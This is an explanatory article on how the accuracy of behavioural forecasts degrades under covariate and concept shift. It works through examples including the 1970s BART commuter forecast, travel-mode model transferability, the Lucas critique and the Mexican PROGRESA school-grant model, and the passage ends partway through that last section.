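# Predicting human behaviour when conditions change: how accuracy falls over time and how to report it

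## The basic ideas: choices, conditions and kinds of change

Forecasters in many fields predict what people will choose, answer or do, such as which commuters will take the train, how many patients will see a doctor next month, or which customers will buy again. Most use a model, meaning a rule estimated from past records of people's circumstances and responses. Some models start from an economic theory of what people want and can afford. Others use an algorithm to find the link between circumstances and choices, with little theory. Both kinds assume that future people and conditions will resemble those in the records.

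Conditions often change, as when a city opens a railway, a government alters a pension rule or a virus closes the shops. *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, uses the term model drift for the loss of performance that follows when real-world data come to differ from the training data. Its example is a fraud detector built before the pandemic, which might do poorly afterwards because people had begun to shop differently. Several kinds of change can cause model drift, and they need different remedies.

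### The prediction task

Let X be everything a modeller has recorded about a person and a situation, such as age, income and the length of a trip. Let Y be the response, such as whether the person drives. A prediction rule f takes X and returns a guess, f(X). A loss function assigns a penalty to each guess based on the true response. The simplest one gives 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. Accuracy is then the share of right guesses in a test set, which contains cases the modeller kept out of the training data.

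Accuracy is therefore an average that depends on both the rule and the population. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. The same model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

### Who is there, and how they respond

The probability of meeting a given situation together with a given response splits into two factors:

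P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which people and situations occur, and how often. P(Y|X) describes how people in a given situation respond. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, people might take more long trips but respond to a long trip as they did before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that people respond differently to the same recorded situation.

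The terms vary by field. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), researchers who work on data streams usually call this pair virtual drift and real drift, and some use "concept shift" only for sudden changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses "outcome shift" for a change in P(Y|X).

Covariate shift can lower accuracy even though nobody responds differently, because the new mix may contain more of the cases the model always predicted poorly, or cases too rare in training for the model to learn much from. Cai and colleagues created both situations with census data. They first trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, whose employment they expected to be easier to predict because most are still in school. Its accuracy on the general population was 66%, and a new model with more people of all ages in its training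 data reached 73%. They then trained a model on data that included every age but too many young people. That model reached 69%, and reweighting the same records to resemble the general population raised accuracy to 80%. So when the training data cover everybody, a modeller can sometimes correct for covariate shift without collecting new data.

Concept shift is harder to repair, because old records describe responses that people no longer give. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) says it is the hardest type for any model that learns from examples, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the link between X and Y. But concept shift does not always lower accuracy. If a rule predicts "drives" for every long trip, and the share of long-trip travellers who drive rises from 70% to 90%, the rule becomes more accurate.

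Temporal shift is distribution shift over time. It can involve either factor or both, and it may be abrupt or gradual. Regular cycles are a borderline case. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not count hotter summers and cooler winters as drift because they are predictable, but a model trained on a single winter would still meet new conditions in summer. Modellers must also choose how much history to use. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains that estimates from a short, recent window are noisy, and that a longer window reduces the noise but includes observations from conditions that no longer hold.

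### Causes that nobody recorded

Whether an event counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which variables the modeller includes in X. Suppose a bus company doubles its fare. If X includes the fare, the increase is a covariate shift, and a model trained on data with varying fares may predict passengers' reactions well. If X leaves the fare out, the data show the same people making the same trips less often, which looks like a change in behaviour, or concept shift.

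The mechanism is easy to write down. For an unrecorded cause U,

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, U = u) × P(U = u|X),

where the sum runs over the possible values of U. Let U be car ownership, and suppose that on short trips 90% of owners drive and 10% of everyone else does, in a borrowed car. If 80% of travellers own a car, 74% of them all drive. If ownership falls to 50%, so does the share who drive. Owners and non-owners behave exactly as before, yet a dataset without car ownership shows a drop of 24 points in P(Y|X).

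*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that changes in unobserved variables usually cause the shifts that analysts observe, and that a hidden cause of both X and Y can produce covariate and concept shift at once. In the paper's simulation, Y rises with X within every environment, but a regression on X alone, fitted to pooled data from all the environments, has a negative slope. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about the hidden cause improved the predictions.

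The employment model is an example of this, because Cai and colleagues deliberately left educational attainment out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so the omission appeared as concept shift between the states. When they added education back and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

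Outside such constructed tests, concept shift, whatever its cause, seems common in data about people. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets using 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent kind, although existing benchmarks implicitly concentrated on covariate shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this prevalence in tabular data to missing variables and hidden causes. Images differ because people label the same picture in much the same way everywhere. Since missing variables can produce concept shift, a large measured shift is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

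A commercial example shows how hard the two are to separate in practice. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online retailer that wanted to predict churn, defined as no second purchase within a year of the first. The training data covered customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the firm launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, having never before offered more than 20% off. It later applied the model to customers who first bought between October 2013 and February 2014. AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random churner above a random returning customer, fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

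Duan and colleagues found both kinds of shift. The later customers had visibly different features, and large discounts sent by email were associated with more churn in the earlier data but less in the later data. They suggest that discounts had once signalled disengagement and now helped to retain people. This is plausible, but the promotion may also have attracted new bargain hunters whom the 368 recorded features did not identify. The link would then have reversed without any individual reacting differently to a discount. More than a year also separates the two groups of customers, so the promotion may not be the only cause.

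### Options that were not there before

Some changes introduce things that are absent from the training data. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) uses the term "expansionary virtual drift" for a move into a previously unseen part of the input space, such as trips longer than any on record. The list of possible responses can also grow. When a city gets its first railway, no earlier record shows anyone choosing between a train and a car, and a model limited to bus and car cannot predict that anyone will take the train.

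Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the new situations lie outside the training data. The measure requires the old response to a situation that never occurred in the old data, so any value for that response would be consistent with those data. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing responses only in situations that appear in both datasets.

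As a substitute, Chen and Xia map the old population of situations onto the new one by minimising distance plus a term that makes the solution unique. This pairs new situations mostly with nearby old ones, and the average difference in response across the pairs measures concept shift. The measure is well defined and can be estimated, but it depends on a chosen scale of distance, and two neighbouring situations may draw different responses even when nothing has changed over time. The choice of scale matters a great deal for a new means of transport, because a train may be close to a bus in price and close to a car in speed.

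### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Suppose a model predicts whether people will drive. Of all trips, 60% are short, and the model is right for 90% of these. The other 40% are long, and it is right for 70%. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%. Later the mix becomes 40% short and 60% long, and accuracy on long trips falls to 50% because long-distance travellers have changed their habits. Accuracy is now 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%, a loss of 16 percentage points. To divide the loss between mix and behaviour, we also need the accuracy if only the mix had changed and the accuracy if only behaviour had changed.

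| | Old mix (60% short, 40% long) | New mix (40% short, 60% long) |
|---|---|---|
| Old behaviour (70% right on long trips) | 82% | 78% |
| New behaviour (50% right on long trips) | 74% | 66% |

Changing the mix first lowers accuracy from 82% to 78%, and changing behaviour then lowers it to 66%, so the mix accounts for 4 points and behaviour for 12. Singh and colleagues use this order in their standard two-way decomposition. Changing behaviour first lowers accuracy from 82% to 74%, and changing the mix then lowers it to 66%, so each accounts for 8 points. Both calculations are correct, but they differ by 4 points because each adds those points to the change that comes last. The 4 points arise only because the two changes happened together: the share of long trips rose by 20 points and accuracy on them fell by 20 points, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

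Banks meet the same problem when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the common practice of replacing one input at a time and rerunning the system. The resulting split depends on the order of replacement, and they compare several ways to remove that dependence. One is to average the results over all possible orders. This gives the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among those who produced it. In the trip example, it attributes 6 points to the mix and 10 to behaviour. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same rule directly to changes in a model's performance. Cai and colleagues instead use an intermediate population weighted towards the situations common to both periods. With their preferred weights, that population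 has equal numbers of short and long trips, and the split is again 6 and 10.

Averaging avoids choosing an arbitrary order, but it still divides the shared 4 points by convention. The exact calculation also needs up to 2^k runs for k inputs, or 1,024 for ten. Every hybrid world has to make sense, as Mei and Lin point out, and it may not when one change happened only because of another. If the people who moved to long trips are the ones with the new habits, "new mix, old behaviour" describes a population that could not have existed. An analyst who reports such a split should therefore state the order or the averaging rule.

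The total also doesn't show where accuracy changed. In the example, accuracy on short trips has not changed at all. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, a trivial overall difference that could still include serious harm to one group of patients.

### Forecasts with known and unknown conditions

A forecast of behaviour usually depends on future conditions, such as fuel prices or unemployment. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster takes the true values of those conditions as given and predicts only the response, while in an unconditional forecast the forecaster has to predict the conditions too. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression VII*, a software guide, uses these terms, but many economists say "ex post" and "ex ante". Giles (2013) warns on his econometrics blog that having to predict the conditions can be a major source of error.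 The distinction disappears for conditions known in advance, such as public holidays.

Conditional forecasts are the fairer test of whether a model describes behaviour correctly, while unconditional forecasts show what a planner could have known in advance. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a model assumes that each 10% rise in fuel prices adds 2 percentage points to the share of people who take the bus, when the true effect is 3 points. Prices rise by 20%, and the share goes up by 6 points. The conditional forecast, which uses the true price, is 4 points. A forecaster who used the same model but wrongly expected prices to rise by 30% would have made an unconditional forecast of 6 points, which matches the outcome only because the two errors cancel.

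Scenario forecasts are conditional in a looser sense, since the conditions are assumptions. In the American bank stress tests that Mei and Lin discuss, banks project their losses under a baseline and a severely adverse economic scenario. If the economy follows neither path, a gap between projected and actual losses does not by itself show that the model of borrowers was wrong. To test the model, someone has to run it again with the conditions that occurred.

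### Persons, shares and changes

Accuracy also depends on whether the forecast is about a group or individuals. Suppose 30 of 100 commuters take the bus, and a model names 30 people as bus riders but is right about only 15 of them. Its forecast of the group share is exact, because the 15 people it wrongly named balance the 15 riders it missed. Its accuracy for individuals is only 70%. A rule that nobody takes the bus would be just as accurate for individuals, but would forecast a share of zero. Errors that cancel are acceptable when deciding how many buses to run, but not when choosing which people to send offers to.

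Predicting a change is a different task from predicting a level. If the share of bus riders rises from 30% to 33%, a forecast of 31% is only 2 percentage points off the new level, but it predicts only a third of the change. A forecast of 29% is off by 4 points, which may still seem respectable, but it gets the direction wrong. People who want to know what a new policy will do are usually interested in the change, and accuracy in predicting levels is a poor guide to accuracy in predicting changes.

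This is why forecasters need a persistence baseline, the forecast that people will do what they did last time. For an individual, it repeats the previous choice, and for a group, it repeats the previous share. It can be hard to beat where habits are strong, and a model that fails to beat it has added nothing to the old records. Because the baseline always predicts zero change, it predicts that nobody will use an option that did not exist last time.

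Finally, the response Y may be something people say or something they do. A stated preference is what people say they prefer or would choose, whether in a survey, a hypothetical choice or a written instruction. A revealed preference is inferred from their actual choices, which have real consequences. Researchers can ask people about a railway that does not exist yet, but they can observe choices only among options that people really had. Stated and revealed preferences can differ, so if a model is trained on survey answers and then used to forecast purchases or journeys, what Y measures changes even if the people and conditions stay the same.

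## Commuters and a new railway: the San Francisco forecast of the 1970s

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, is an electric railway that opened around San Francisco Bay in the early 1970s. Daniel McFadden, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to test whether a model fitted to people's existing journeys could forecast their use of a new means of transport. He reported that it could, as the model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of journeys to work and the actual share was 6.2%. Figures that a colleague published in 1977 suggest that the model was much less successful than this.

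*The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) describes the gravity models that transport planners relied on at the time. A gravity model divides a city into zones and assumes that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. It is of little use for predicting the effects of a rerouted bus or a new railway, and because it combines the people in each zone, it loses useful facts such as whether a person has a car available. In 1971 McFadden proposed modelling each traveller's choice instead. His team surveyed commuters in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

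### From preferences to probabilities

The model starts from random utility. Each option i gives a person some level of satisfaction, or utility:

U_i = V_i + ε_i

V_i is the part a modeller can calculate from recorded facts such as time and cost. ε_i stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as a dislike of crowds. The person takes the option with the highest total. The modeller cannot see ε_i, and so can only give a probability:

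P(i) = Pr(V_i + ε_i > V_j + ε_j for every other option j)

To get a usable formula, McFadden assumed that the ε terms are independent across options and all follow the type I extreme value distribution, for which Pr(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Suppose ε_i equals t. A rival j then loses to i if ε_j is below t + V_i − V_j, which has probability exp(−e^(−t) × e^(V_j − V_i)). Independence allows us to multiply these probabilities over all the rivals. Averaging the product over the possible values of t, whose density is e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), gives

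P(i) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−S e^(−t)) dt, with S = Σ_j e^(V_j − V_i),

where the sum includes i itself. Substituting u = e^(−t) turns the integral into that of e^(−Su) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Hence

P(i) = e^(V_i) / Σ_j e^(V_j).

This is the multinomial logit formula. The psychologist Duncan Luce had reached a formula of the same form in 1959 from a different starting point. In *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, McFadden (2001) says he proved that if the ε terms are independent and identically distributed, the formula is consistent with random utility only if they have this distribution.

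### How a new option enters

V_i is usually a weighted sum of an option's attributes, with the weights, or coefficients, estimated from choices people have already made. Kenneth Train, a member of McFadden's project, reported one set in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977). He fitted the model to 771 workers who, before BART, drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. Each minute on a bus lowered V by 0.0259 and each minute of walking lowered it by 0.0689, so commuters disliked a minute of walking about 2.7 times as much as a minute on a bus. The ratio of the walking coefficient to the cost coefficient implies that they would pay 2.43 times what they earned in a minute to avoid a minute of walking.

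If people value a minute on a train as they value a minute on a bus, the model needs no separate coefficient for a railway. For example, a commuter might drive with probability 70% and take the bus with probability 30%. Compared with the bus, BART would save her 30 minutes of riding per round trip but add 20 minutes of walking, with everything else the same. Its V differs from that of the bus by 30 × 0.0259 − 20 × 0.0689 = −0.60. Since e^(−0.60) is about 0.55, BART gets 0.55 times the weight of the bus, or 16.4 against 30 for the bus and 70 for the car. Dividing each weight by the total of 116.4 gives 60% for the car, 26% for the bus and 14% for BART. Structural models of policy also hold preferences fixed and recalculate the choice under new constraints.

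The logit model contains a constant for each option, which captures the average effect of "everything else", meaning all the attributes nobody recorded. Before BART opened, nobody could estimate its constant from data. Train therefore gave driving to a BART station the same constant as driving to a bus, and gave walking or taking a bus to BART the same constant as walking to a bus.

### The red bus and the blue bus

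In the example, the car and the bus each lost about 14% of their earlier probability to BART, so their ratio stayed at 70 to 30. The ratio always stays the same when an option is added, because P(i)/P(j) = e^(V_i − V_j) depends only on the two options being compared. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It makes forecasts for new options easy to compute, but those forecasts can be absurd.

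In the standard counterexample, commuters choose between a car and a red bus. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* assumes that the two are equally fast and that only travel time matters, so half the commuters take each. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. All three options have the same V, so the logit formula gives each a third, and the buses' combined share rises from 50% to 67%. In reality, car drivers would have no reason to switch, and the two buses would split the original 50% between them.

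The independence assumption causes this error. Whatever a person privately likes or dislikes about the red bus applies equally to the blue one, so the two ε terms are identical. The formula treats them as separate draws, which gives buses two chances to be the person's best option. BART differed from buses but shared enough with them for the same error to be a concern, so the logit forecast might exaggerate the total use of public transport.

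### The forecast and the outcome

In a table in McFadden's Nobel lecture covering 631 people, the model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of their journeys to work, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The actual share was 6.2%. The official 1973 forecast was 15%. The Spanish text describes this as a share of "collective" trips, but McFadden's 2002 article describes it as a share of all work trips. He also writes there that the official forecast was based loosely on gravity models "with a dollop of BART boosterism". McFadden admits that his group was lucky to come so close, given the standard errors. Two standard errors either side of 6.3% gives a range of about 1% to 11%.

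The figure is a conditional forecast because it is based on the times and costs that each person actually faced once BART was running. It also seems to leave out the option of walking to a BART station. Train's paper compares predicted and actual shares for all seven ways of getting to work, and again without that option.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted, all options (%) | Actual, all options (%) | Predicted, no walking to BART (%) | Actual, no walking to BART (%) |
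|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| *All BART* | *12.3* | *6.8* | *6.3* | *6.2* |

With all options included, the model predicted 12.3% for BART and the actual share was 6.8%. The famous pair of numbers appears only in the restricted comparison, for which Train removed the four people who had walked to BART, 0.63% of his sample. That percentage implies a sample of about 635 people before the removal and 631 after it, and 631 is the number in McFadden's table. Once the two kinds of bus trip are added together, every predicted and actual share in that table also matches Train's restricted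 figures to the first decimal. McFadden doesn't mention the exclusion in either of his accounts, though in the later one he says the group was partly "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

Train had a sound reason for the restricted comparison. He wanted to know whether the model worked apart from the one option it had clearly got wrong, and under IIA the predicted shares among the remaining options are still valid when that option is removed. But he made this diagnosis after seeing the results, and nobody could have known beforehand which option to leave out.

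So cancelling errors are not the main reason the total was close. Among the ways of reaching a BART station, the model overpredicted walking by 6.9 points and underpredicted the other two by about 1.4 points combined, which offset only a small part of the error. Errors in the predictions for individuals do cancel. McFadden's table groups people by how they later travelled and adds up their predicted probabilities. Of the 40 BART riders the model predicted, 11.2 come from the 39 people who rode BART and 28.8 from people who travelled some other way. This does not in itself show that the model failed, because even correct probabilities would give some chance of riding BART to people who end up choosing something else. The model did pick up relevant differences between people, since the average predicted probability of using BART was 29% for actual riders and 5% for everyone else.

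The persistence baseline, which repeats the shares in Train's pre-BART sample, gives BART a share of zero. That was 6.8 points too low, while the model was 5.5 points too high and the official forecast about 8 points too high. Across driving alone, carpool, bus and BART, the model put a net 7% of commuters in the wrong category, compared with 11% for the baseline. The samples before and after the opening differed in size, so some of the apparent change in shares may reflect who was in them.

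### Why the model expected so many walkers

Train considered three explanations, beginning with IIA. He fitted two other models in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then pick a particular bus or train. Neither model has the IIA property. The logit model had overpredicted total public transport use by 37%, and these two overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. He concluded that IIA was not the main cause, though the better model reduced the error enough to suggest that IIA contributed.

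Commuters may also have judged BART differently from a bus. They might have minded each minute less on a comfortable train, or minded the walk more because large car parks surround many stations. When Train fitted new models to data from after the opening, he found no significant difference in how people valued riding, waiting or walking. But the constant for walking to BART, which he had earlier set to zero as for the bus, was significantly negative. This meant that something the model's variables didn't measure put people off that option.

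The remaining explanation was bad data. The project had calculated the 1972 walking times from a computer model of the 1965 transport network, and the 1975 times from a model of the network planned for 1980. It deleted the bus lines that did not yet exist in 1975 but left the walking times unchanged. As a result, the average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the 1972 sample as in the 1975 sample, although the bus network had barely changed. Understating the walk to a bus would lead the model to overpredict bus use, which it did even when people who walked to BART were left out.

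Train called these conclusions tentative because the project was still preparing hand-calculated walking times. They point to an unknown constant and faulty inputs rather than a change in commuters' tastes between 1972 and 1975. McFadden concluded that forecasters should also ask people what they would do in well-designed hypothetical choices, because the answers can supply some of the information missing from data on past journeys.

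### Using a travel model years later

The BART test combined two changes, the passage of three years and the arrival of a new option. Transport researchers use the term temporal transferability for the narrower question of whether a model fitted in one year still works in another. A planner who fits a model to this year's survey and applies it to a road that will open in ten years assumes that the model will still work then, and that people will trade time against money as they do now.

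Fox, Daly, Hess and Miller (2014) examined this for models of how and where people travel in the Greater Toronto and Hamilton Area. In *Combine and conquer*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) cite the Toronto work as an example of why a more advanced model that fits existing data better does not necessarily forecast better, which their field has only sometimes acknowledged. Fitting a model means adjusting it to reproduce choices people have already made, and some of the patterns that improve the fit may be specific to the year of the survey.

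The point matters more now that many researchers use flexible models, which learn how inputs relate to choices with little behavioural theory and often fit travel data very well. Hess and van Cranenburgh set out to test whether models with a behavioural foundation work better in new settings. They say most of the field believes this, but not necessarily on the basis of evidence.

### Trained on middling trips, tested on short and long ones

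The first dataset, DECISIONS, comes from a University of Leeds survey that tracked people by GPS. It has 12,524 trips by 540 people, who travelled by car, bus, train, taxi or bicycle, or on foot. The second has 80,943 trips in London by 31,921 people, who walked, cycled, took public transport or drove. Both record real journeys. The shortest are under 100 metres, and the longest are about 106 kilometres in DECISIONS and 40 kilometres in London.

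Hess and van Cranenburgh sorted the trips in each dataset by distance into ten bands of equal size. They trained four models on bands 3 to 8 only, which covered trips of roughly 2 to 12 kilometres in DECISIONS and 1 to 7 kilometres in London. Two of the models have a behavioural basis. Nested logit groups similar options and allows the ε terms within a group to be correlated, which is the usual fix for the red bus problem. In London the grouping made no difference, so the model reduced to ordinary logit. Decision field theory, from mathematical psychology, describes preferences that shift while a person thinks about the options. The two flexible models were a small neural network and XGBoost.

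Hess and van Cranenburgh scored the models by log-likelihood. For each trip, they took the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the option the traveller chose, then added these logarithms over all trips. Dividing the sum by the number of trips and undoing the logarithm gives a typical probability, which is easier to read. About two-thirds of the held-out trips in the table below lie outside the distances on which the models were trained.

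| Model | DECISIONS, training trips (bands 3–8) | DECISIONS, held-out trips (all bands) | London, training trips (bands 3–8) | London, held-out trips (all bands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested or ordinary logit | 65% | 65% | 48% | 47% |
| Decision field theory | 65% | 65% | 48% | 51% |
| Neural network | 70% | 69% | 49% | 51% |
| XGBoost | 68% | 66% | 49% | 47% |
| Weighted average of the four | – | 70% | – | 52% |

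Figures can be compared only within a column, because some distances are easier to predict than others whatever the model. Inside the training range, the flexible models predicted better in every band, by a wide margin in DECISIONS and a small one in London. Part of their lead in DECISIONS came from fitting the training trips closely. Compared with training, the neural network did slightly worse on held-out trips from the same bands and nested logit did better. The reported changes imply that the gap between them shrank by about half.

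Even this smaller lead may overstate the flexible models' advantage. Hess and van Cranenburgh held out individual trips rather than whole people, and DECISIONS contains an average of 23 trips per person, so someone's journey to work on Monday could be in the training data and the same journey on Tuesday in the test data. They consider the effect negligible because no model had information about who made which trip. But a flexible model could still match a repeated journey by its combination of times and costs.

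Outside the training range, neither family of models was consistently better. In DECISIONS, nested logit clearly beat the other three models in band 9, just above the training distances, but the neural network did comparatively well in band 10, the longest trips. In London, the neural network was slightly ahead in bands 2 and 9. The behavioural models were clearly better on the shortest trips, but on the longest, decision field theory did best and ordinary logit did very badly. A good fit to the training data can be a poor guide to accuracy on other trips. XGBoost almost tied for first on the London training trips, but on the held-out trips of all distances it was nearly level with ordinary logit at the bottom.

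These results partly support the belief that theory helps in new settings, but whether it does depends on the theory and the direction of the change. A logit model can also extrapolate badly, because the curve that fits people's response to travel time at distances of 1 to 7 kilometres may be wrong at 30 kilometres.

### Weights that depend on distance

Since no model was best everywhere, Hess and van Cranenburgh combined all four. The combined probability of option i on a trip of distance d is

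P(i) = Σ_m w_m(d) × P_m(i),

where P_m(i) is the probability from model m and the weights w_m(d) add up to one. A second neural network sets the weights, with trip distance as its only input. It learned them from bands 2 to 9, while the four models stayed as they were after training on bands 3 to 8. Bands 2 and 9 therefore served as a rehearsal, in which the network could observe how each model performed just beyond its own data. Bands 1 and 10 played no part in any training and provided the final test.

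For trips within the range of training distances, the two flexible models, XGBoost and the neural network, received almost all the weight, with XGBoost favoured on shorter trips and the neural network on longer ones. For trips below that range, ordinary logit received nearly all the weight in London. In DECISIONS, nested logit received only a small share and the other three models split the rest about equally. For trips above the range, nested logit received most of the weight in DECISIONS, while in London the neural network kept a large but shrinking share as logit and decision field theory gained.

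The combination had the best overall score on held-out trips in both datasets, and it was best or joint best in nine of the ten bands in DECISIONS and eight in London. On the two unseen bands together, the typical probability rose from 70% for the best single model to 71% for the combination in DECISIONS, and from 54.0% to 54.5% in London. These gains are modest, but a forecaster does not know in advance which single model will be best. The best single model was the neural network in DECISIONS and decision field theory in London.

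Some of the gain comes from averaging itself. Suppose one model gives the true choice a probability of 90% on one trip and 10% on another, and a second model does the reverse. Each has a typical probability of 30%, because averaging logarithms gives a confident mistake a lot of weight. An equal mixture of the two models gives 50% on both trips. Combining models that fail on different trips would therefore help even if the weights did not depend on distance.

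This experiment tests a change in trip distance, not time. The short, medium and long trips all come from the same surveys, and the available options stayed the same. It therefore mainly tests covariate shift into unfamiliar situations, as described in the previous section, and cannot show whether the same people would choose differently ten years later. Hess and van Cranenburgh say that their method works with any variable that leaves its earlier range, but time would be difficult to use. A 13-kilometre trip is only slightly longer than a 12-kilometre one, whereas one year may closely resemble the last or, as in 2020, hardly resemble it at all. To learn weights for such changes, the network would have to be trained on earlier abrupt changes, and most travel surveys contain few or none.

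## School grants and early-retirement offers: predicting responses to an untried policy

McFadden's team assumed that commuters would value time and money in the same way once the railway opened. Governments and employers make a similar assumption when they forecast the response to a new tax, grant or pension rule. But a new policy can change people's expectations, and therefore how they respond to the same circumstances. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the large forecasting models of his time did not account for this, so simulations with them could give no useful information about alternative policies. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

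### Why a fitted relation can depend on policy

Lucas began with the standard method. A forecaster describes the economy with an equation such as

y_(t+1) = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t),

where y_t is the state of the economy in year t, x_t includes the policies in force, e_t stands for random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, the forecaster changes x and keeps F and θ as they were.

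Lucas's objection was that F and θ summarise the decisions of consumers, workers and firms, who do what seems best for them in their situation. Most of their decisions depend on the future, so they must have some view of future policy. A firm that buys a machine, for example, cares about next year's taxes. If the government adopts a new rule and people understand it, their view changes, and so do their decisions, F and θ. A forecaster who keeps θ fixed assumes that people's expectations about policy stay the same even though the policy has changed.

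A simplified version of Lucas's example about consumers shows how this works. A household receives a grant of x this year and has a probability ρ of receiving the same amount next year. It wants to spread the money evenly over the two years. If it plans on the expected total, this year it spends

c = (x + ρx)/2 = x × (1 + ρ)/2.

Suppose the government has always renewed 20% of grants. A regression of spending on grants gives a coefficient of 0.6, so it predicts that a grant of 1,000 pesos adds 600 pesos to this year's spending. The government then promises to renew every grant, and households spend the full 1,000 pesos, although their preferences have not changed. This is a concept shift, because the relationship between grants and spending has changed. The cause is the renewal rate ρ, which was not recorded. Recording it would not have helped, because it never varied in the old data.

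To show how large such errors could be, Lucas used the investment tax credit, a tax reduction for firms that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated its effect as if firms expected any credit to be permanent. But a firm has more reason to hurry if the credit will soon end. In Lucas's model, switching on a credit raises the amount of capital that firms want in proportion to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

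where r is the annual cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, p is the chance that an existing credit continues next year, and q is the chance that the government introduces one when there is none. Lucas took r as 14% and δ as 15%. A permanent credit that nobody expected (q = 0, p = 1) then gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, and the most extreme case gives about 7 times as much. These are calculations rather than measurements. They assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought that more realistic delays would make the multiples somewhat smaller.

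The best-known application is to the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each partly mistakes a general rise for a rise in the price of their own product. Data from years with the same average inflation rate show a stable link between inflation and output. But if the government permanently raises inflation, suppliers come to expect the higher rate, and output is no higher than before.

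Lucas accepted that the same models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations and corrected for recent errors, which let them track gradual changes in θ. But these corrections need data from after the change, which a planner doesn't have when choosing between untried policies.

### School grants in rural Mexico

Economists usually respond to the critique by building a structural model. They write down people's goals and constraints, estimate the goals from past choices, and work out what the same people would choose under new constraints. This works only if the goals stay the same when the constraints change.

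PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997, provided an unusually clean test. It paid poor rural families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. Monthly payments rose from 70 pesos in third grade to 255 pesos for girls and 225 for boys in ninth grade. With some other aid, they made up about a quarter of average family income. For the evaluation, the government randomly divided 506 villages into 320 whose families could receive grants from autumn 1998 and 186 that served as controls. Families in the two groups were alike on average, so comparing them in the same year separated the effect of the policy from differences in people or time.

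Todd and Wolpin (2003) estimated their model without any data on how families behaved after receiving grants. The figures here are from their 2003 working paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*; they published the final version in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. The sample consisted of landless households with a married woman under 50. It included 1,362 households in the control villages, nearly all observed in both 1997 and 1998, and 1,949 in the treated villages, for which they used only the 1997 data.

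School was free, so the data contained no families who faced different prices for attending. Todd and Wolpin used the wages that children could earn instead, because a child who goes to school gives these up. Their simplest version has one child, who could earn w. Schooling is worth α + ε pesos to the parents, where α is the average value and ε varies between families with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. Parents choose school if this value exceeds the lost wage. A grant b reduces the loss to w − b, so

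P(school) = 1 − Φ((w − b − α)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before the programme b was zero for everyone, but differences in w were enough to estimate α and σ. For parents whose child could earn 6,000 pesos a year, a grant of 2,000 reduces the cost of schooling to that of a family whose child could earn 4,000. The method needs something that affects wages without affecting how much parents value school. Todd and Wolpin used the distance from the village to the nearest city, along with assumptions about how wages rise with age.

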